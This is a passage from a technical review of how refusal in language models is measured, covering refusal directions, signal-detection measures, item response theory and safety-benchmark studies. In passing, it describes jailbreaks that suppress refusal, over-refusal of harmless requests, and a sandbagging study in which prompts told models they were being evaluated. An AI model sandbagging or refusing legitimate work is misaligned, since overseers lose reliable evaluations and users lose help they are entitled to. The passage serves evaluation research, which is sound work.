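Refusal words emerge late in a model's layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracks 17 refusals layer by layer. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. According to the paper, this doesn't identify the point that causes the refusal.

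More recently, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that more than one direction can control refusal. They searched for directions along which the probability of refusal rises steadily, and found cones of them with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions also controlled refusal. They also found directions that were independent in the strict sense that suppressing one barely changed how strongly the other appeared in the activations at any layer. The effects became weaker as they searched for more independent directions.

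Refusal could depend on several directions and still have a single liability, since human liability is also the sum of many separate influences. If refusal depends on a weighted sum of a request's positions along five directions, that sum is the liability, and researchers just need to find the weights. The liability model would be harder to apply if refusal came from separate mechanisms with separate thresholds, any one of which could trigger it.

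We could tell these possibilities apart, because models with separate thresholds can have equal refusal rates but respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Suppose that model A has one working mechanism, which refuses 90% of requests. Model B has two independent mechanisms that each refuse 68%, and together they also refuse 90%. Fine-tuning then weakens A's mechanism and the same mechanism in B by one probit. A's refusal rate falls to 61%, but B's falls only to 78%. If refusal depended on a single liability that varied equally across requests in both models, the two rates would have fallen by the same amount.

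Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence for a shared sum. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to declining questions that leave out necessary information. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect in all three models tested. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The paper calls this "a shared one-dimensional control knob." The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model expressed moral disapproval or confusion.

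Part of this similarity may be a ceiling effect. At the strength reported in the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction the researchers used, so even quite different mechanisms would look alike. Weaker settings followed the same overall trade-off, which is better evidence of similarity. But suppressing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that the models declined for other reasons, such as missing information. The evidence therefore supports a single liability to refuse harmful requests better than it supports a single liability for every kind of refusal.

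Over-refusal may also need separate treatment. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations spread over more dimensions when models refuse harmless requests than when they refuse harmful ones, so a single direction may capture over-refusal poorly.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Comparing harmful and harmless requests can't separate recognizing harm from refusing, because chat models usually do both when a request is harmful and neither when it is harmless. Arditi and colleagues also used their log-odds score to remove exceptions to this pattern from their data, dropping harmful requests that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0.

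In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it.

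The harmfulness signal would be a poor measure of the liability. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed this signal. In the refusal equation, it would capture part of q, the effect of the request, but miss most of f, the effect of this fine-tuning. A researcher using it would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned models were about as inclined to refuse as their parents.

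According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. But *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its answer. Both findings could be right if jailbreaks work in different ways.

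A harmfulness signal may also reflect something much simpler than harm. In their twin study, Chang and colleagues measured a harm direction in 75 separately pretrained models, and in 71 of them its readings largely depended on the last token of the instruction. Without adjusting for that token, a researcher could have mistaken differences in how requests end for differences in harm. The readings did contain other information, since models with the same training recipe still agreed fairly well after this adjustment on which requests had high readings, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes.

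### When a reasoning model's refusal is settled

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning, or trace, before they answer. The trace often begins with a neutral word such as "Okay," so the probability of "I cannot" at the first token is no longer useful for predicting refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used resampling to measure how much a model's reasoning trace affects its compliance. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline requests to four open-weight reasoning models. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers from each trace, and an automated judge scored every answer for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied substantially less among answers that followed the same trace than among answers that followed different traces. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of scores for answers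 from the same trace averaged 0.003.

This shows that the trace affects the outcome for some requests. But as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, getting the same outcome every time doesn't show that the trace has no effect. A model that refuses a request all 25 times may have been certain to refuse before the trace began, or its reasoning may reach the same conclusion each time.

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, they took 32 requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the variation dropped sharply near the beginning, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it declined more gradually. Because the researchers selected requests where the trace mattered most, these patterns may not hold for typical requests.

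Small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the distilled model complied. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0 over 15 continuations each. The openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have inherited these associations between openings and compliance. If so, the associations would be part of w, the interaction between model and request in the refusal equation.

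Suppose half of a model's traces for some request lead to refusal and the trace determines the answer. The best possible log-odds score is 0 before the trace and far above or below 0 after it. The early score would still give the correct refusal rate, which is what we need to compare models, but we couldn't use it to predict which answers will be refusals. Researchers can also estimate the rate by sampling many traces, but this loses the speed that made internal scores attractive.

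Measuring refusal partway through the reasoning trace can miss differences between models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates refusal from activations, and applied it throughout the trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the trace, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, conclude from experiments on a distilled Llama model that refusal depends jointly on the activations and the text of the reasoning, so a complete measure might need both.

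### From a correlate to a measured liability

Many numbers inside a model will correlate with refusal without being the quantity that determines it. The most demanding requirement for a measured liability is that nothing else about the request or the model helps predict refusal once we know the score. A given score should imply the same chance of refusal for plain and disguised requests, in every language, and in a base model and all its fine-tunes.

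A refusal direction calculated from English requests may not measure liability in other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated such a direction and checked how much of it appeared with harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% appeared for nearly every combination of language and model, although 27% appeared for Swahili in Llama. They measured activations rather than answers, so the models may still have refused many of these requests. If they did, the English direction does not measure liability in those languages, but it might if the models mostly complied.

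Comparing models also requires a common unit for the score. Oppong and colleagues found that the raw score gap between harmful and harmless English requests was about 50 times as large in Qwen 2.5 as in Mistral. The place to measure the score also differs between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures it at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could put models on the same scale by setting 0 at the score where each model refuses half the time and dividing by the size of that model's sampling noise. This should be easier within a lineage, because fine-tunes start as copies of the base model.

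Changing the score should also change refusal by the right amount. Wollschläger and colleagues required only that the probability of refusal rise steadily as they pushed further along a direction. To count as a liability, a score must pass the stricter parallel-shift test when researchers change it directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

The most useful test would be to predict differences between fine-tunes that a benchmark can't detect. Suppose two fine-tunes of one base model have log-odds scores of 9 and 7 on every request in a set of 500. We would expect 0.06 failures to refuse from the first and 0.46 from the second, so both would usually score 100%. On harder requests that lower both scores by 6, they should refuse 95% and 73% of the time. If they refused equally often, the score would not be measuring liability. If the prediction held across many pairs of fine-tunes, researchers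 could use the score to study inherited tendencies that don't yet appear in the models' answers.

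## Experiments that separate the refusal threshold from recognition of harm

A model that starts refusing fewer harmful requests may have become less willing to refuse requests of any kind, or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can often separate these explanations by also testing the model on harmless requests, without looking inside it. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone.

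### Two distributions and a bar

The theory assumes that each request has a position on a single scale and that the model refuses every request above some threshold. Harmful requests sit higher on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Refusing a harmful request is called a hit, and refusing a harmless one is called a false alarm.

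Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0 and 2, and the bar is at 0.5. In terms of refusal, 93.3% of harmful requests and 30.9% of harmless ones would be above the bar. Researchers observe only these two rates, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and work backward from them:

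d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the probit. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The criterion, c, is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between the means, which is −0.5. A lower c means more refusal of both kinds of request.

Now suppose that the model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 93.3% to 84.1%. Here are two possible causes:

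| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Higher bar | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |
| Poorer discrimination | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1 | −0.5 |

The last two rows are easy to tell apart, but only with the harmless requests. The distinction matters because the causes need different remedies. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty changes, and that the remedies for this would fail if their ability to see faults were declining.

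A parallel shift changes c but not d′, so checking whether d′ stays constant is the parallel-shift test applied to harmless and harmful requests instead of hard and easy ones.

Neither c nor d′ shows what happens inside the model. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* simulated people judging whether lines were long or short. The lines had tails that made them look 13% longer or shorter, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The simulated observers kept the same threshold throughout, but the illusion changed c and had no effect on d′. Likewise, a prompt that made every request seem more harmful would lower c just as much as one that made the model stricter about the same perceived harm. Geneticists face the same ambiguity with the sex difference in pyloric stenosis. d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, so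 it can be low in a model that recognizes harm but answers anyway.

### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might tell the model to be "safety-first," an explicit one gave conditions for refusing, and the most detailed also covered uncertain cases.

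They then calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity. They estimated the size of each factor's effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Share for d′ | Share for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

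The shares for prompt family exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Because d′ is a difference between two probits and c is half their sum, random error in the two rates affects d′ twice as much as c. The sizes of the changes are easier to compare. Average c was 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, so the probits of both refusal rates rose by about 0.25. The clearest difference in d′ was between prompts to answer (2.46) and prompts to rely on evidence (2.25), which is equivalent to moving the two probits about 0.1 each in opposite directions. By this measure, the effect on the criterion was about two and a half times as large. It was also more consistent, since c was lower under prompts to refuse in all 13 models.

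Clearer prompts lowered the refusal threshold (c) from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed how well models told harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41). So if a developer adds detailed safety rules to a system prompt and the model refuses more harmful requests, the developer should expect it to refuse more harmless ones too.

The analysis counts every response other than an outright refusal as a failure to refuse, even one that declines the harmful part and offers a safe alternative. Prompts that asked for safe help raised the share of responses offering such alternatives from 2.8% to 6.8%. To the extent that these responses replaced refusals, they raised c without making the model more harmful.

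The results for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are much less precise because each received only 28 to 30 requests, while the ten open-weight models each received 850. Only eight of the 28 requests given to all 13 models were unsafe. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from a different set of requests than the best open-weight model's 3.02. The main result doesn't depend on the frontier models, because the shares for prompt family were 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c with the ten open-weight models alone.

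Hosted models can also have more than one refusal threshold. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a provider's input filter, the model itself and an output filter can each stop a response. On a set of harmless requests that sound risky, an input filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If we treated the total as the model's own refusal rate, we would mostly be measuring the filter. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded blocked responses, which avoids this mistake but may remove some of the most alarming requests from the sample.

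On the same 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the open-weight models, which is a problem for any account with a single liability. If models differed only in the b and f of the refusal equation, their criteria would vary but their d′ would be the same. Harmfulness must therefore affect refusal more in some models than in others, and this variation is part of w, the interaction between model and request. A study of inheritance would then need to estimate the heritability of d′ and c separately.

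### A blank image

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tests the effect of adding a plain white picture, which contains no instructions, to a request. The researchers gave 17 open-weight models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without the picture. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings.

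The picture clearly changed c in 17 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. In 14 settings, refusal changed clearly on both sets of requests, and each time it either rose on both or fell on both. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank picture, but neutral text of the same length did not in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could make the comparison. The researchers don't know why some models become stricter and others more permissive.

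Moving in the same direction is a weaker requirement than moving by the same amount. The last two columns below, calculated for this reference, apply the parallel-shift test to the study's refusal rates.

| Setting | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Change in points (harmless, harmful) | Probits, harmless | Probits, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | +11, +16 | +0.68 | +0.70 |
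| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −16, −33 | −0.85 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% | +27, +2 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 43.6% → 20.2% | 93.9% → 69.6% | −23, −24 | −0.67 | −1.03 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | −20, −20 | −1.14 | −0.77 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | +1, −24 | +0.07 | −0.67 |

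Gemma and LLaVA fit the liability model very well. In LLaVA, the picture lowers refusal of harmful requests by twice as many percentage points as refusal of harmless ones, but the shifts in probits are almost identical. The Qwen model fails the test. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was so close to the ceiling that some difference in points was inevitable, but its probit shift on harmful requests was also less than half its shift on harmless ones. In MiMo, percentage points instead make the effect look uniform. With reasoning on or off, the picture lowers both refusal rates by about the same number of points, but the probit shifts differ by more than a third of a standard deviation.

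We can extend the test to every setting, because the standard error of a change in d′ is twice that of the change in c. Of the 17 settings with a clear change in c, eight are consistent with a parallel shift and nine are not. In most of the nine, the two sets still moved in the same direction, so a shared shift accounts for only part of the change.

The individual requests provide a stricter test. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, so the answers contained almost no sampling noise. If the picture added a constant to every request's liability, requests would cross the threshold in only one direction. The study's paired log odds imply that Gemma newly refused about 156 harmless requests and newly answered about 10, which is close to that pattern. But MiMo without reasoning newly answered about 400 and newly refused about 90, so the picture must have changed which requests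 MiMo was most inclined to refuse, as well as its overall inclination.

The study also examined when the picture takes effect during processing. These models process their input from left to right, so a picture placed after a request cannot alter how the model processes the request's own words. The picture still clearly changed c in 14 of the 19 settings where it came after the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers took the picture's average effect on the activations at the last input token and added it to requests without a picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, whereas adding a random change of the same size had no clear effect. This suggests that the picture acts late, near the decision to refuse. But the model could also reassess the request's harmfulness at that stage, and the researchers make no claim about whether it does, so the ambiguity Witt and colleagues described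 remains.

### When the two distributions have different spreads

Like the parallel-shift test, the formulas for d′ and c assume that the two distributions have the same standard deviation. If harmful requests vary more than harmless ones, lowering the refusal threshold reduces the calculated d′, even though the distributions have not changed.

Airport security has exactly this problem. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners search images of bags, and in one condition told them to be readier to report a prohibited item. Their d′ fell, as if the instruction had made them worse at seeing weapons. A measure that allows for unequal spreads stayed constant:

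d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by that for bags with a prohibited item, and Sterchi and colleagues set it at 0.6. The standard deviation is larger for bags with a prohibited item probably in part because some items are much harder to spot than others. The same could easily be true of harmful requests, which range from blatant to heavily disguised.

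The error in d′ can be large. In an example from *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026), the signal distribution has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the noise. An observer whose true d_a is 1.18 gets a d′ of 1.33 with a high bar and 0.67 with a low one. Researchers can't detect the problem from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, because some combination of d′ and c fits any pair exactly. They need several pairs from the same observer with the bar in different places.

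Language models can have unequal spreads too. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and compared the probabilities they gave to their right and wrong answers. The estimated ratio of spreads was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. Cacioli also tried to move the threshold by changing the temperature, but this altered how well the probabilities separated right from wrong answers, so changing the temperature may be a poor way to collect the extra pairs. Cacioli did not test refusal, and the ratio for harmful and harmless requests could be quite different.

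Unequal spreads could explain the Qwen result. If its liabilities were 2.5 times as spread out for harmful requests as for harmless ones, a uniform shift would produce changes of about 0.75 probits for harmless requests and 0.30 for harmful ones. But unequal spreads can't explain every failure of the parallel-shift test. Besides testing Gemma-3-12B with the picture, the blank-image study gave it the same requests with a long passage of neutral text. The text raised its refusal rate to 29.6% for harmless requests and 90.7% for harmful ones, shifts of 1.16 and 0.59 probits. If the spreads are fixed, every uniform shift should move the two probits in the same ratio. The ratio of the harmful shift to the harmless shift was about 1 for the picture and 0.5 for the text, so at least one of them did more than shift all the liabilities equally.

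Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment could provide better estimates of the spreads because it has 24 pairs of rates for each model. They assumed equal spreads when drawing their curves instead of estimating the ratio of the spreads. Such an estimate would be valid only if the prompts mainly moved the refusal threshold, which their results suggest is roughly true.

### From changed inputs to changed models

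System prompts and pictures change only a model's input, so later models in the lineage can't inherit their effects. These experiments show that refusal can shift roughly as the liability model predicts, but not that fine-tuning shifts it that way or that later models keep the shift.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it also changed models' parameters. It studied when a model recommends an action rather than when it refuses. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores the tool from −3 to 3 by how much closer it would bring conditions to normal. The humidifier scores 2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one.

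In a curve fitted to each model's share of "Yes" answers at each score, the slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion. This design puts all the models on the same external scale, which ordinary refusal benchmarks lack. Across 44 open models, sensitivity tended to rise with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B crossed 50% at 2.18 and −1.10. Whether a tool would help affected the models' answers much more than how much it would help, so the smooth curve is only an approximation.

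Dong and colleagues then steered four models toward "Yes" by adding a direction to each model's activations. They trained an unsteered copy of each model to imitate the steered version, which built the change into the copy's parameters. In this report's terms, each copy is a derived model with a known parent.

| Model | Slope, parent → derived | 50% crossing, parent → derived |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 |
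| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 |

The criterion moved toward acting in all four models, although the change in Gemma fell just short of significance. No slope changed significantly, but this is firm evidence of stability only for Qwen3.5 and Gemma, where the researchers could rule out all but small changes. Mistral's slope fell by more than a quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether that was chance because the experiment was too imprecise.

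Much of the shift was a stronger preference for the word "Yes," because most of it reversed when the researchers reworded the questions so that "No" meant acting. Some of the shift went beyond this preference, because the derived models also became readier to act on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. On those benchmarks, the two models compared with copies trained only to favor "Yes" shifted more than the copies did.

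Training the same four models on correct answers raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and also brought the criterion close to zero. Fine-tuning can therefore move the criterion mostly by itself or together with the slope, depending on the training. If refusal works similarly, the parallel-shift test should succeed for some fine-tuning recipes and fail for others.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's models happen to include one relevant parent and child, Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the parent on the output of a larger reasoning model. The d′ is 2.29 for the parent and 0.98 for the child, which is far from a parallel shift. But this is a single pair, and the experiment limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the child's reasoning before it reached a decision.

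## Latent-trait models fitted to safety benchmarks

Signal detection theory describes a model by its refusal rates on two groups of requests, and treats the requests in each group as random draws from one distribution. Item response theory instead estimates a separate threshold for every request. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. On a safety benchmark, AI models replace the students and requests replace the questions.

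### A threshold and a slope for every request

A common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(refusal) = σ(a(θ − t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the AI model's latent trait, which is the same for every request. Each request has its own threshold, t, which is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of refusing it, so a disguised request has a higher threshold than a blatant one. Each request also has a slope, a, which determines how sharply the chance of refusal rises with θ around the threshold.

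Like the logit-link models described earlier, this is a threshold model with logistic noise, e. The AI model refuses whenever a(θ − t) + e is above 0. Dividing by a gives

θ + e/a > t

The left side is a liability, and t is the threshold it has to cross. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81/a, so a steep slope means little noise. Suppose two requests both have a threshold of 0, but their slopes are 0.5 and 2. A model with θ = −1 refuses the first 38% of the time and the second 12% of the time. A model with θ = 1 refuses them 62% and 88% of the time, so the second request is much better for telling which model is stricter.

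In the refusal equation, θ corresponds to μ + b + f, and −t corresponds to q. If all the slopes are equal, the formula omits w, the interaction between model and request. Unequal slopes allow only one kind of interaction, in which a model's general strictness affects the refusal of some requests more than others. The formula has no term for a weakness specific to one model and one jailbreak, so that weakness is treated as noise.

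Unequal slopes also complicate the parallel-shift test. If fine-tuning raises θ by 1, the log-odds of refusal rise by 0.5 for a request with slope 0.5 and by 2 for a request with slope 2. A change in θ alone would therefore fail the test if the easy and hard requests had different slopes. A fairer test would divide each change in log-odds by the request's slope, estimated from other models.

### One liability or several

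Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model separately to each of eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 AI models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team collected one answer from each AI model to each request, at temperature zero. After they dropped requests on which all the models got the same result, 5,067 remained.

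The researchers also tried a simpler version in which all the requests on a benchmark share one slope. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the extra slopes improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected the simpler version on all eight benchmarks. Of two standard criteria for choosing between models, AIC favored separate slopes on every benchmark, but BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored a shared slope on seven. The researchers chose separate slopes because the slope estimates varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

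Some of the variation in slopes between requests is due to chance. In one check, the model was fitted to half of the AI models, and the slopes of the 25 requests with the steepest slopes were then re-estimated from the other half. On HarmBench, the new slopes were 38% as steep. With assumptions that discourage extreme slopes, which the main results use, the figure rose to 76%. The slopes probably differ, but by less than the raw estimates suggest.

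Each of the 134 models with complete data then had eight values of θ, one per benchmark. The researchers used factor analysis to see how few hidden quantities could reproduce the correlations between them. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful.
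- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Its correlation with strictness is 0.65.

The count of three factors is uncertain. When the researchers fitted all the individual answers at once, the two-dimensional model had the best BIC, and they treat only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. The factor labels are also uncertain, because Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench also consist of harmful requests. Some of the separation between factors may come from the scoring, because the benchmark groups match the scoring methods. Language models judged all four strictness benchmarks, phrase matching scored both contextual-harm benchmarks, and a classifier and a text-similarity measure scored the other two.

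Within the strictness group, θ on HarmBench and θ on SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with θ on OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. A high score on OR-Bench-Hard means answering harmless requests, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This supports a single liability to refuse but counts against a single "safety liability" that would make a model do well on every safety benchmark. Averaging the three scores would partly cancel out the trait they share.

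Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no sign of this trade-off, perhaps because many of their rates were near zero, whereas OR-Bench-Hard contains requests that many models refuse. If models differed only in strictness, and the benchmarks measured it without error, the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard would be −1. The actual correlations leave about 41% to 55% of the variance unexplained. Part of this is measurement error, and part is presumably the variation in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

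### A uniform shift in caution

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested what happens when a prompt makes a model more cautious. They were studying sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Their system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to all 196 requests taken from HarmBench in some runs, and in others only to the kind of harm that the model handled worst or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

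When the instruction applied to everything, the median increase in θ was 1.69. If θ is normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 1, this would move an average model past about 95% of the others. For a request the model had refused half the time, the refusal rate would rise to 84% with a slope of 1 and 97% with a slope of 2. The selective instructions raised θ by only 0.24 to 0.35.

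If the general instruction changed only θ, the answers should look like those of an ordinary but stricter model. The researchers checked this with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its θ. A model that refuses many disguised requests but answers blatant ones would have an improbable pattern. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 57 of the 61 runs with selective instructions, but only 4 of the 21 runs that used either of two wordings of the general instruction. Those two wordings therefore acted roughly like a uniform shift. The third wording, which gave the model an incentive to be cautious, did not, since the statistic flagged 7 of its 10 runs.

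This is weaker evidence than a parallel-shift test would give, because a model that refuses nearly everything has few failures in which an odd pattern could appear.

### Guardrails in ten languages

A request may get past a model's guardrails more easily in Swahili than in English because models are generally less strict in Swahili, because this model is, or because of something in the translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, extended the logistic model to separate these explanations:

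P(safe answer) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (t + γ + τ)])

The new terms are all 0 in English. In any other language, δ is the change in one AI model's strictness, γ is the extra difficulty the language adds to all requests, and τ is the extra difficulty it adds to one request. The researchers put the languages on a common scale by choosing the 40 requests whose results changed least between languages and assuming that τ was close to 0 for them.

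Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ for a language would not change any prediction. The answers alone therefore cannot show whether Swahili requests have higher thresholds or models have lower liabilities in Swahili. How the effect is divided between the two depends on the assumptions used in fitting.

The researchers tested 315 harmful requests in ten languages on 61 model configurations, collecting ten answers for each combination, about 1.9 million in all. The largest dimension had over seven times the variance of the next. Models that refused requests for one kind of harm generally refused the others. This agrees with the strictness factor in the 192-model study. The benchmark had no set of harmless requests, so it couldn't reveal a separate trait for handling them.

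English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family. The size of this effect depends on the scale:

| Grok configurations | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Bengali | Gap in points | Gap in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 | 0.51 |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 0.21 |

The gap without reasoning is five times as large in percentage points but only about two and a half times as large in probits. The probit values were calculated for this reference.

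The τ term also helped find faulty translations. The highest values came from a request about how to hot-wire a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. Only 43% of the Bengali answers counted as safe. Without a separate term for each request, this error would have made the models' Bengali guardrails look weaker than they were.

### Choosing requests near the threshold

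A request that a model almost always refuses reveals little about how strict the model is. In the two-parameter model, the information that one answer provides about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of refusal. An answer is about 25 times as informative when P is 50% as when it is 99%, and doubling the slope makes it four times as informative. Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose each request according to the model's earlier answers.

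Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. They looked for the number of requests at which its ranking of the models had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The last column shows the result for the better of two methods that chose requests at random.

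| Benchmark | All requests | Requests used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing needed far fewer items on some benchmarks, but selecting items at random worked as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench. SafetyBench and WMDP use multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure refusal directly.

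Adaptive tests would reduce the number of requests needed to measure each model in a large lineage, but very short tests are too imprecise for comparing close relatives. Ten ideal requests with a slope of 2 would estimate θ with a standard error of 0.32. This may be enough to rank a varied collection of models, but not to reliably separate two siblings whose θ values differ by 0.3.

In the same study, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, but their values of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart on θ. However, a score of 99.9% means one failure in 1,000 requests, so the θ of a model near the ceiling depends on very few answers. Item response theory can't supply information missing from the benchmark, so measuring these models well requires requests with higher thresholds.

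Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that the slopes and thresholds apply to the set of models they tested and are not fixed properties of the requests. A test calibrated on unrelated chat models might therefore work poorly for fine-tunes of one base model.

### When both too little and too much cause failure

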